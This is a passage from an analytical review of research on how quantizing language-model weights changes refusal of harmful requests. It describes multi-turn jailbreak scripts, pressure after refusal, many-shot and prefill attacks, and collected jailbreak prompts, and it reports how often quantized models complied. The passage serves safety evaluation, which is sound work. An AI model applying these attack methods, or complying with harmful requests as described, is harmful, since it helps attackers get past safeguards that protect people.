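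Compliance rates cannot test the hypothesis, because a roleplay prompt counts as a failure whether the model dropped the character or stayed in character and refused. A direct test would put harmless requests in the same fictional frame at each precision and check whether the model stays in character. If it still does at Q2_K while harmful roleplay requests fail, the hypothesis is wrong.

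## Multi-turn and many-example jailbreaks at lower precision

Each prompt in the four-family experiment was a single message. A jailbreak can also extend over several turns of conversation or fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying. For these attacks, the model has to keep track of earlier turns or pick up a pattern, and rounding could damage that ability as well as refusal. Banterhearts ran two follow-up experiments on such attacks in March 2026, neither of which has been peer reviewed.

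### Seven scripted conversations and a direct request

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 139* (2026) covers 9,600 conversations with Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each model ran at six precisions from Q8_0 to Q2_K, with Q3_K_M in place of Q3_K_S and no 16-bit build. Every build was tested on 50 harmful behaviours derived from JailbreakBench, each presented as a direct request and through seven scripted conversations.

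One script is a control, with a few harmless exchanges before the request. The others escalate the topic gradually, build a professional pretext, distract the model with a creative task, establish a persona, narrow a general question step by step, or spread the request over several milder turns. The harmful request comes in the fourth or fifth turn, and the keyword rule from the earlier experiment scores the reply. The scripts are fixed, so an attacker who adapts to the model's answers would probably succeed more often.

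Averaged over all builds, the direct request succeeded 23.5% of the time. Success rates for the scripts ranged from 19.9% for gradual escalation to 32.3% for distraction. Compliance varied with precision for all eight (p < 0.0001 for each).

### Direct and multi-turn slopes

Banterhearts fitted a separate line for each model and strategy, which gave 4 slopes for direct requests and 28 for the scripts. The average slope was −0.0793 per bit for direct requests and −0.0536 for the scripts, so the success of direct requests rose faster as precision fell. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.702) under Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread.

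| Model | Direct request | Average of seven scripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.170 | −0.058 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.099 | −0.090 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −0.089 | −0.071 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.040 | +0.005 |
| Average | −0.079 | −0.054 |

A high p-value means that a gap of this size would often arise by chance if the true averages were equal. It does not make equality likely, because large differences in either direction would also fit the data. There are only four direct slopes, and they run from −0.170 to +0.040. The published slopes give a 95% interval for the difference that stretches from scripts being 0.11 per bit steeper to their being 0.16 per bit shallower. Between Q8_0 and Q2_K, that is the difference between scripts gaining about 50 percentage points more than direct requests and gaining 75 points less. (The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.60 instead of 0.702, which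 changes nothing.)

To show that the two slopes are equal, Banterhearts would have had to define the largest negligible difference and show that the whole interval lies within it. It ran such equivalence tests between precision levels but not between the slopes. Banterhearts' later synthesis, *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), lists multi-turn amplification as "not detected" and notes the lack of a power analysis. It also calls the slopes comparable, but four models are too few to establish that.

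The order of the two averages depends on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the direct slope is −0.049 and the average script slope is −0.052.

Floor and ceiling effects also influence the script averages. The distraction script has the shallowest average slope, −0.022, partly because Qwen already complied with 98% of those prompts at Q8_0, while Llama 3B refused all of them at every precision. The persona script's average slope is −0.068, close to that of the direct request. The finding that roleplay ranked last in the four-family experiment therefore doesn't hold for this wording and set of models.

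Banterhearts also reports "amplification ratios" as high as 49, which divide a script's success rate by the success rate of direct requests on the same build. The 49 comes from Qwen at Q8_0, where the distraction script succeeded on 98% of requests and direct requests succeeded on 2%. At Q2_K the rates were 100% and 60%, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio measures how much more often a script succeeds than a direct request at a given precision, and in this case it fell as precision fell.

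### Pressure after a refusal

In a second phase of 1,000 conversations, Banterhearts began with a direct request and answered any refusal with eight follow-up messages, such as appeals to authority or emotion. A conversation counted as broken if the model complied with any of them. The table shows how many of the conversations in which the model first refused were later broken.

| Model | Q8_0 | Q6_K | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K |
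|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 of 47 | 4 of 48 | 34 of 46 | 33 of 41 | 16 of 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 of 37 | 13 of 38 | 13 of 41 | 24 of 48 | 41 of 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5 of 49 | 4 of 49 | 36 of 48 | 38 of 45 | 3 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 of 43 | 33 of 33 | 32 of 32 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

At Q4_K_M, Llama 1B still refused 92% of direct requests and Qwen 96%, but both stopped refusing under pressure in about three-quarters of conversations, compared with fewer than one in ten at Q6_K. This is the best evidence in either experiment that a longer exchange can expose damage from quantization that direct requests miss.

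The scoring makes the result hard to trust. A conversation counts as broken if any one of the replies to its eight follow-ups lacks a stock refusal phrase. In Llama 1B's broken conversations at Q4_K_M, only about two of the eight replies lacked one on average. When a judge model rescored a large set of replies from this phase, it agreed with the keyword rule on only 33% of those at Q4_K_M.

Qwen's apparent recovery at Q2_K is a selection effect. At that precision, it complied with 30 of the 50 requests immediately, so only the 20 it was most likely to refuse were left to test.

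### Many examples of compliance

A many-shot jailbreak, which Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, puts a series of harmful questions with compliant answers before the real question. The model may continue the pattern and answer it. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 140* (2026) tested this on the same four models and six precisions, with 1, 4, 16, 64 or 128 examples, two message formats and 50 behaviours, for 12,000 prompts in all.

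In the first format, the examples are a transcript typed into one user message, much like a mock assistant turn. In the second, each example is a real pair of user and assistant turns with the chat template's own markers, so the sender must control the message history, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

The main scores came from a judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rather than from the keyword rule. The judge belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, although Banterhearts says its family differs from those of all the tested models.

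The table gives compliance rates with the two formats combined, from 100 replies per cell.

| Model | Precision | 1 example | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q8_0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Q3_K_M | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| | Q2_K | 11% | 10% | 62% | 48% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Q8_0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | Q3_K_M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| | Q2_K | 7% | 2% | 0% | 7% | 41% |
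| Llama 3.1 8B | Q8_0 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| | Q3_K_M | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| | Q2_K | 2% | 27% | 46% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Q8_0 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 32% | 40% |
| | Q3_K_M | 19% | 27% | 20% | 28% | 53% |
| | Q2_K | 85% | 82% | 65% | 92% | 99% |

The many-example attack hardly worked on any of the three Llama models at Q3_K_M or higher precision, however many examples the prompt contained, but it worked on all three at Q2_K. On Llama 1B, going from 1 example to 128 added 61 points at Q2_K and nothing at Q8_0, so extra examples mattered only once the weights were very coarsely quantized.

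For Qwen, the same change raised the success rate by 38 percentage points at Q8_0 but only 14 at Q2_K, where a single example already succeeded 85% of the time. Most of that difference arises because the Q2_K rate could rise by at most 15 points. On the log-odds scale, the gains are closer, at about 3.5 for Q8_0 and 2.9 for Q2_K.

The experiment had no condition without examples, so it cannot show whether quantization helps this attack more than it helps a direct request. The prompts behind Qwen's 85% contained one example, although Banterhearts describes them as having none.

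Adding examples did not always increase compliance. Llama 8B's compliance at Q2_K peaked at 16 examples, which Banterhearts attributes to the model handling very long prompts poorly, though it did not test this. The project also fitted a power law, compliance = a × N^b for N examples. The exponent b ranged from 0.15 to 0.77 in the nine better fits and did not consistently rise or fall with precision. Each fit rests on at most five points, so the exponents are weak evidence.

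### Message format can hide the effect of precision

The combined rates conceal a large difference between formats. This is Qwen's compliance with 128 examples:

| Precision | Typed transcript | Real chat turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 | 2% | 78% |
| Q6_K | 4% | 76% |
| Q5_K_M | 2% | 82% |
| Q4_K_M | 4% | 86% |
| Q3_K_M | 36% | 70% |
| Q2_K | at least 98% | at least 98% |

With real chat turns, the attack worked even at Q8_0, and precision made little difference until Q2_K. With the typed transcript, it almost always failed down to Q4_K_M, but its success rate rose steeply at lower precision, much as it did for Llama 1B with DAN-style prompts. Between Q4_K_M and Q3_K_M, the success rate fell for real chat turns and rose for the typed transcript, and the combined rate rose from 45% to 53%.

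On Llama 8B at Q2_K with 16 examples, real turns succeeded 92% of the time and typed transcripts never did. Llama 1B was more erratic. Its typed transcripts succeeded on 72% of requests with 16 examples, none with 64 and 56% with 128. Samples of 50 don't swing that far by chance. Banterhearts drew the examples from one pool of 100 templated pairs, so the prompts in a cell probably shared much of their text and tended to succeed or fail together, which would make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

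Prompt length alone also had some effect. In 3,000 further prompts, Banterhearts placed a harmful request after roughly 500, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens of harmless text. At Q2_K, compliance rose with length from 20% to 52% on Llama 1B and from 62% to 100% on Qwen. It rose only from 4% to 12% on Llama 8B, and it fell from 10% to 4% on Llama 3B. At Q8_0, no model's compliance exceeded 8% at any length.

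### Why the direct-request slope more than doubled

The direct-request slope in the multi-turn experiment is −0.079 per bit, 2.6 times the −0.030 in *Conclusive Report 134-137*. Much of the gap arises because the multi-turn experiment leaves out the 16-bit builds that flattened the earlier slopes. Both experiments have published direct-request rates at Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K. Fitting one line per model to only those three precisions, on the same bit scale, gives average slopes of −0.055 for the earlier experiment and −0.079 for the multi-turn one.

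Banterhearts also counted bits differently in the two experiments, putting Q2_K at 2.5 bits per weight in the first and 3.35 in the second. Using the first experiment's values for Q2_K and the other shared formats would change the second experiment's slope only to about −0.077.

The models account for the rest of the gap. The table shows how direct-request compliance changed between Q8_0 and Q2_K.

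| Model | Four-family experiment | Multi-turn experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% to 77% | 6% to 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% to 17% | 26% to 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% to 83% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7% to 30% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | – | 2% to 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 14% to 90% |

For the two models tested in both experiments, the average rise was 24 points in the later experiment and 45 in the earlier one. The later experiment's overall average was steeper because of the two models that replaced Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B.

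Both experiments used the same keyword detector, so a difference in scoring method can't explain the gap, though the detector's errors may again differ from model to model. In the first phase of the multi-turn experiment, the detector's agreement with the judge fell from 82% at Q8_0 to 54% at Q2_K. In the later synthesis, Banterhearts gives that experiment's rates an uncertainty of about ±15 percentage points, based on a kappa of 0.104. Banterhearts describes this kappa as agreement between two judge models, but in the original report it is agreement between the keyword rule and one judge. In either case, a kappa can't be converted into a margin in percentage points.

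Llama 3.1 8B has the steepest slope for direct requests, but it is also the most doubtful case. By the keyword rule, it complied with 88% of direct requests at Q3_K_M and 90% at Q2_K. In the many-example experiment, the judge found 1% and 2% compliance with one example, and 0% and 4% when the request followed a short harmless text. An example of compliance should make the model more willing to answer, if it has any effect.

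The keyword rule may have mistaken many of this model's refusals for compliance. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the rule and the judge agreed on 93.5% of all many-example replies at Q3_K_M. The added text may also have changed how the model responded or how it worded its refusals. Banterhearts has judge labels for the multi-turn experiment but publishes their agreement with the keyword rule broken down only by precision, so readers cannot recompute the slope for Llama 8B from the published figures.

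Llama 3B poses a different problem, because its trend reversed. At Q8_0 it complied with none of 30 direct requests in the first experiment and 13 of 50 in the second, a difference too large to be due to chance. Banterhearts attributes such discrepancies to the choice of requests, which is plausible because the same model complied with 48% of AdvBench requests at that precision. Separating that effect from other changes in the setup would require results for identical requests in both experiments.

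## The same bit-width with different quantizers

The experiments described so far varied the number of bits within one family of formats, so they cannot separate the effect of bit-width from the effect of the quantizer. Kadadekar compared GGUF builds at different quantization levels with AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same models. At roughly 4 bits per weight, the AWQ and GPTQ builds refused harmful requests much less often than the Q4_K_M builds did. They still refused less often under a different scoring method, but the size of the gap changed. The software and sometimes the judge also changed with the quantizer, so the comparison does not isolate the quantizer's effect.

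### What the 51 rows contain

Each row in the data set is one build of one model. Forty rows come from the GGUF ladder, five from AWQ and six from GPTQ. The models are Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion weights. Phi-2 has no AWQ row because the AWQ software does not support its architecture. Kadadekar measured changes against the 16-bit original, or against Q8_0 for the two 7B models.

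Every build received 735 quality prompts, covering tasks such as summarisation, question answering and code, and 468 safety prompts. The refusal rate again combines the 100 AdvBench requests with the 120 prompts of the four-family experiment. The paper calls this rate "direct refusal", but 90 of the 220 prompts use a jailbreak wrapper.

The paper is not independent of the Banterhearts reports, so its agreement with them is not replication. Its safety data extend those of Technical Report 134 to more models and formats, and Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) presents the same 51 rows. *Self-Quantized Phi-2 (GPTQ 4-bit) for Quality-Safety Correlation Research* (Kadadekar, 2026), the page that accompanies one of the builds, lists it as part of the Banterhearts programme.

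### Three ways to spend about four bits

Banterhearts reports refusal rates for the four smaller models, scored both by keyword rule and by a judge. The table includes Q3_K_S because it has fewer nominal bits per weight (3.5) than AWQ and GPTQ (about 4.0), while Q4_K_M has more (4.85).

| Model | Scored by | 16 bits | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_S | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Keywords | 93.6% | 90.5% | 80.0% | 31.8% | 25.5% |
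| | Judge | 100.0% | 99.5% | 96.4% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Keywords | 76.4% | 66.4% | 95.0% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| | Judge | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Keywords | 84.1% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 59.5% | 36.4% |
| | Judge | 91.8% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2 | Keywords | 58.6% | 55.0% | 56.4% | – | 3.2% |
| | Judge | 70.0% | 72.7% | 78.2% | – | 41.9% |

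When replies were scored by keywords, Llama 1B's refusal rate fell by 62 percentage points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. It stayed at about 90% under Q4_K_M, which uses less than one extra bit per weight. That small difference in bit-width can't explain the gap, because Q3_K_S uses fewer bits than AWQ or GPTQ and the model still refused 80% of the time. All four models refused more often under Q3_K_S than under AWQ or GPTQ, under every scoring method Banterhearts used.

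Bits per weight alone therefore do not determine the refusal rate. Llama 1B's GGUF curve gives an expected rate between 80% and 90% at 4 bits, but the rate with AWQ is about 50 points lower. A dose-response trend needs a separate line for each quantizer, because a slope fitted across all three formats would mix the effect of precision with the effect of the method.

AWQ and GPTQ differ clearly only on Qwen 1.5B, where the 95% intervals are 53–65% for AWQ and 31–43% for GPTQ. Banterhearts suggests that Qwen's safety training, which used direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), may have made it more resilient to AWQ, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the 1.5B model. Qwen 7B had the same kind of training, and its refusal rate fell by about 14 points under AWQ and 19 under GPTQ, a much smaller gap than on the 1.5B model.

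### How much of the fall depends on the scoring

In the table, the keyword rule and the judge differ most for Phi-2 under GPTQ. The keyword rule classified 3.2% of replies (7 of 220) as refusals, which would mean the model has practically stopped refusing. The judge classified 41.9% as refusals, down from about 70% before quantization.

For Llama 1B and Qwen 1.5B, the falls are also 8 to 24 points smaller when measured by the judge than by the keyword rule. For Llama 3B, both methods give a fall of 21 to 23 points in both formats, even though their 16-bit rates are very different.

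The gap exists partly because the quantized models phrased refusals differently, and the keyword rule can miss the new wording. Llama 1B at 16 bits most often opened with "I can't assist with", while its AWQ build most often opened by saying it could not provide instructions. Under GPTQ, Phi-2's most common opening no longer resembled a refusal.

Kadadekar's summary by format uses the judged rates. The third column below gives the paper's figure, which is the largest change in either direction among the models tested. The last column gives the largest fall, which for the GGUF formats was calculated from the judged rates that Banterhearts publishes.

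| Format | Builds compared | Largest judged change, in points | Largest judged fall, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | none |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

For most of the GGUF formats, the largest change is an increase in refusal, usually in Phi-2. The paper's figure of 16.4 for Q2_K looks like an error, because no judged rate in the data changes that much and Technical Report 142 gives 9.1 for the same cell. The 16.4 matches the keyword-based rise in refusal for Llama 3B. With 9.1 in its place, no GGUF format changed judged refusal by more than 10 points in any model.

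The two largest falls in judged refusal rate must come from Mistral 7B or Qwen 7B, because the rates for the four smaller models fell by 44 points at most. The judged-refusal table in Technical Report 134 leaves the cells for those 7B results blank. Measured by keywords, neither 7B model's refusal rate fell by more than about 19 points under either format. If the published maxima are right, the keyword rule understated the damage in at least one 7B model, although it usually overstates the damage here.

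### What changed along with the quantizer

Llama's judged rates appear to mix labels from two judges. Banterhearts switched from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemma 3 12B, but apparently not for the Llama GGUF builds. Gemma labelled the AWQ and GPTQ replies, but the final data still contain 3,780 Qwen labels, exactly enough for the refusal and truthfulness prompts of the 14 Llama GGUF builds. The fall in Llama 1B's judged refusal rate from 100% to 62.6% therefore appears to compare Qwen's labels with Gemma's, and Qwen labelled every 16-bit reply a refusal.

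Qwen 1.5B and Phi-2 give the cleaner comparison, because Gemma labelled all their replies. Their Q4_K_M builds stayed within 3 percentage points of the 16-bit refusal rate. AWQ lowered Qwen's rate by 16 points, and GPTQ lowered Qwen's by 30 and Phi-2's by 28. These differences are probably the best estimates in the data set of how the format affects refusal. Both models refused less under GPTQ than at Q2_K, where the rates were 82.9% for Qwen and 79.1% for Phi-2.

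Banterhearts also used different software to run the models, Ollama for the GGUF builds and Hugging Face's Transformers library for the AWQ and GPTQ builds. It measured every change against a reference build in Ollama. The two programs can format a conversation differently, which can affect refusal even without quantization. Testing a 16-bit copy in Transformers on the same harmful prompts would have separated the effect of the software from that of quantization.

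The quality scores give some reason to suspect a problem with the experimental setup. Under AWQ, Llama 1B's scores rose by 8 points on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, and by 26 on ROUGE-L, which compares their wording. Rounding a model's weights should not bring its answers that much closer to the references.

Banterhearts attributes the improvement to compliance, arguing that a model that stops refusing writes longer, more fluent replies, which score better. But *Technical Report 142* states that the quality and safety tests used different prompts, so answers to harmful requests could not have raised the quality scores. A change in chat formatting or reply length is a more likely cause, and either might also have altered refusal. Quality did not improve in every model. *Technical Report 125 v3*, the source of the quality data, found that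 Qwen 1.5B's BERTScore fell by 13 to 14 points under both formats.

There is also only one build for each combination of model and quantizer, so the results can't distinguish a faulty build from a faulty method. Banterhearts made the builds with the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries at default settings and used no safety-related calibration text. The results describe eleven particular files, and the independent four-bit tests in the next section are the better guide to whether AWQ and GPTQ weaken refusal in general.

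### The hidden-danger rule

Kadadekar mainly asks whether someone can skip safety testing when a quantized model still scores well on quality. Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if its refusal rate drops by at least 10 points while its quality rises by any amount or falls by no more than 2 points.

Llama 3B under AWQ is a clear example of a hidden danger. Its BERTScore fell by 0.83 points, well inside the limit. Measured by keywords, the 16-bit model refused 168 of the 220 prompts and the AWQ build refused 118, a drop of 22.7 percentage points. Anyone who checked only quality would have approved this build. Qwen 1.5B's refusal rate fell slightly more under AWQ, by 24.5 points, but this build does not count as a hidden danger because its BERTScore also fell by 13.7 points, which a quality check would have caught.

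Nine builds meet the rule, and seven of them are AWQ or GPTQ:

| Model | Format | BERTScore change | Refusal change, keywords | Refusal change, judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
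| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

Kadadekar describes the judge as the source of the primary safety labels, but the refusal changes used for this classification match the keyword scores. By the judge's labels, none of the three GGUF builds in the list lost 10 points of refusal. The evidence for hidden danger in GGUF models therefore depends on the keyword rule, which is least reliable at low precision. Five of the AWQ and GPTQ builds meet the 10-point threshold under either method.

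The paper's second argument against using quality as a stand-in for safety is that, in all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation is positive for some models and negative for others. Even if quality and safety were unrelated in all six models, six random signs would agree only about once in 32 times, so around 35 of the 36 pairings would split anyway. The result is consistent with quality being useless as a guide to safety, but it does not show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another. The individual AWQ and GPTQ builds are better evidence, because one build that passes on quality but rarely refuses is enough to make quality an unsafe stand-in.

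### A second judge, but no human labels

To check the judge, Gemma, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies drawn from all 51 rows. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.873. This agreement is far higher than that between the keyword rule and Gemma, but the total includes replies to questions about social bias, on which the two models' labels matched 98% of the time. For refusal, kappa was 0.806 on the AdvBench requests and 0.766 on the jailbreak prompts.

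Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds in the table changed category under Claude's labels, but three of them would not qualify under Gemma's. The categories seem to depend on keyword scores, which a new judge cannot change, so the stability of the list is weak evidence about the judges.

Nobody checked either judge model against human labels, and two language models can make the same mistake. Kadadekar considers shared mistakes most likely among the 371 answers with disclaimers that Claude judged more strictly than Gemma. If low precision makes such answers more common, the choice of judge will affect the size of the fall as well as the overall rate.

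### Measurements inside the models

Kadadekar also looked for a sign inside the network that would identify the dangerous builds without testing them on a full set of harmful prompts. This work, also covered in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), used four kinds of measurement on the six 16-bit models and the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds.

The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every quantized build, and it was no more distorted in the hidden-danger builds than in the others (p = 0.606). Neither the spread of probabilities over the first word of the reply nor changes in the models' confidence distinguished the hidden-danger builds.

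These null results are limited evidence against the probes. Refusal, as measured by keywords, fell by at least 12 points in all eleven quantized builds. It fell by 14 to 48 points in the four Qwen builds, the only ones outside the hidden-danger group. The probes therefore had to distinguish between two groups that had both lost refusal, and even a good indicator of refusal loss could fail to do that.

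The first-word measurement also cannot distinguish a model that is certain to refuse from one that is certain to comply, because both have equally narrow spreads. The result therefore does not rule out that quantization changes the opening word.

Kadadekar identified the 5% of neurons in each probed layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. On average, quantization error was 1.39 times as large in those neurons as in the others. This fits the suspicion that AWQ and GPTQ do not protect the weights that refusal depends on, but the excess error was no greater in the hidden-danger builds. Kadadekar did not measure this in the GGUF builds, so it is unknown whether k-quants protect these neurons.

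### Drift in the wording of refusals

A simpler signal worked better within the data set. The drift already described for Llama 1B at Q2_K, towards longer and more varied refusals, also tended to appear in other builds that refused less. Kadadekar combined four measures of this into an index:

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The four measures are the share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly refusals spread across those openings, and the average length of a refusal. Each φ is the size of one measure's change from the reference build, rescaled so that the smallest change in the data set is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly its measure correlates with the loss of refusal.

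For Llama 1B under GPTQ, the share of the most common opening fell by 34 points, the proportion of distinct openings rose by 41 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The index was 0.43, which Kadadekar classes as high risk. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 quantized builds, including all ten in the hidden-danger table. The proportion of distinct openings alone flagged nine of those ten. The other 12 builds flagged by the index were the four Qwen AWQ and GPTQ builds and eight GGUF builds that did not meet the rule.

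Kadadekar chose the weights and the cutoff on the same 45 builds. The index still caught all ten when Kadadekar left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights, but the four measures and the cutoff stayed fixed. Kadadekar therefore presents the index as a screening tool for this data set and says it needs recalibration before use elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that the index is not independent of the keyword refusal rate it predicts. The keyword rule undercounts refusals in unfamiliar words, so drift in wording would almost automatically predict a fall in keyword refusal, even if the model declined just as often. Judged refusal would be a fairer test, and on that measure three of the ten builds the index flagged correctly did not lose 10 points. The index also saves less work than it seems to, because someone must send the model harmful prompts and collect its refusals before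 calculating it, and could then have a judge score the replies directly.

### What the jailbreak prompts add

Kadadekar's paper does not divide its jailbreak results by prompt family, so they can't be used to check the earlier experiment's ranking of family slopes. The published figures allow a rougher comparison between the 100 AdvBench requests and the 120-prompt jailbreak test as a whole. Banterhearts' analysis of refusal wording lists changes in keyword refusal, in whole points, for the most affected builds. These changes appear to cover only AdvBench, so subtracting them from the change over all 220 prompts gives the change on the jailbreak test. For Llama 1B at Q2_K, the result is 68 lost refusals out of 120, the same number as in the four-family tables.

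| Model | Format | AdvBench, change in points | Jailbreak test, change in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q2_K | −57 | −57 |
| | AWQ | −51 | −71 |
| | GPTQ | −59 | −76 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Q2_K | −56 | −45 |
| | AWQ | −15 | −33 |
| | GPTQ | −52 | −44 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | −90 | −27 |

Under AWQ, both models' refusal rates fell about 20 points more on the jailbreak test than on AdvBench. Q2_K produced no such gap, so AWQ may specifically weaken resistance to jailbreak wrappers. But a quarter of the jailbreak test consists of direct requests, and its harmful behaviours come from a benchmark other than AdvBench, so the gap could reflect the requests rather than the wrappers. GPTQ shows no consistent pattern. Phi-2's refusal rate could not have fallen much further on the jailbreak test, because the model refused at most 39 of the 120 prompts at 16 bits.

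All of these scores come from keyword matching, which may misclassify replies from the AWQ builds because their refusals changed wording. Judge labels for the AWQ replies, reported separately for each of the four templates, would show whether attack success rose more with any template than with the direct request on the same 30 behaviours.

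## Prefilled replies and collected jailbreak prompts at four bits

In the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons, the software and sometimes the judge changed along with the quantizer, and nobody checked the labels by hand. Kaya's study avoids most of these problems. It compares three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantized copies, mostly in the same software, and includes human labels for the main test. Kaya also tests whether 4-bit rounding affects refusal differently than random damage of the same size does.

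At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that someone else had started, while Llama 3.2 3B became less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

### The two tests

Kaya tested the main 4-bit build and an 8-bit build, both made with mlx-lm. The 8-bit build shows how much the results vary when rounding hardly affects the model's predictions.

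The prefill test uses 562 harmful requests, each followed by eight prefilled tokens from a copy of the model edited not to refuse. Arditi and colleagues introduced this edit in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Their edited Llama 3 8B could still recite a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the edit does not work merely by blocking stock phrases.

In the jailbreak test, the model receives 400 prompts from the evaluation set of WildJailbreak and writes its whole reply itself. For this data set, described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang and colleagues extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real users' chat logs and grouped them into some 5,700 clusters. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests, and a language model then rewrote each one using two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

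Kaya does not split these prompts into DAN-style and roleplay, and the random mixing of tactics would make such a split difficult. A single prompt can combine a fictional setting, a claim that the usual rules don't apply and a prescribed output format. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports an average of 6.6 tactics per prompt even for prompts from a collection of DAN-style jailbreaks. The jailbreak test therefore measures the effect of quantization on a mixture of styles and can't rank DAN-style against roleplay prompts.

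The tested model always picks its most likely next token, and replies stop after 128 tokens. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, reads the request and reply and decides whether the reply's content does what the user asked, fully or in part. A keyword rule would not work in the prefill test because the forced opening takes up the part of the reply where stock refusals usually appear. As a second check, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labels each reply as safe or unsafe.

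Kaya registered the main tests before collecting data for them. The record is a series of dated commits in a private repository, available on request. This is weaker than a deposit in a public registry.

### Labels change even when rates do not

Kaya ran the same 16-bit weights twice for two models, and the text was identical every time. The 8-bit builds gave reference text almost exactly the same probability as the originals, but most of their replies differed somewhere. In the prefill test, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the original token for token.

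Some of those differences changed the judge's label. The table compares churn (the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction) with the change in the overall rate of harmful replies.

| Model | Churn, 8 bits | Change in rate, 8 bits (points) | Churn, 4 bits | Change in rate, 4 bits (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
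| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the changes in rate at 8 bits is statistically significant. At 4 bits, 104 of Llama's labels changed, 52 in each direction, so the rate stayed the same. A request that a model refuses at 16 bits and answers at 4 bits is therefore not evidence by itself that quantization weakened refusal. The same applies to the three examples from Llama 1B in the Banterhearts appendices.

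Kaya attributes churn to replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny change in the weights can alter an early token and, with it, the rest of the reply. Research on social bias supports this explanation. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the total score. Responses with high uncertainty were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

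*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this idea in reward models, which score replies so that training can favour the better ones. If a model prefers one reply by a margin m at 16 bits, and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the preference flips with probability Φ(−z), where z = |m|/σ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% at z = 0, 16% at z = 1 and about 2% at z = 2. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, between 89% and 100% of flips had z below 2.

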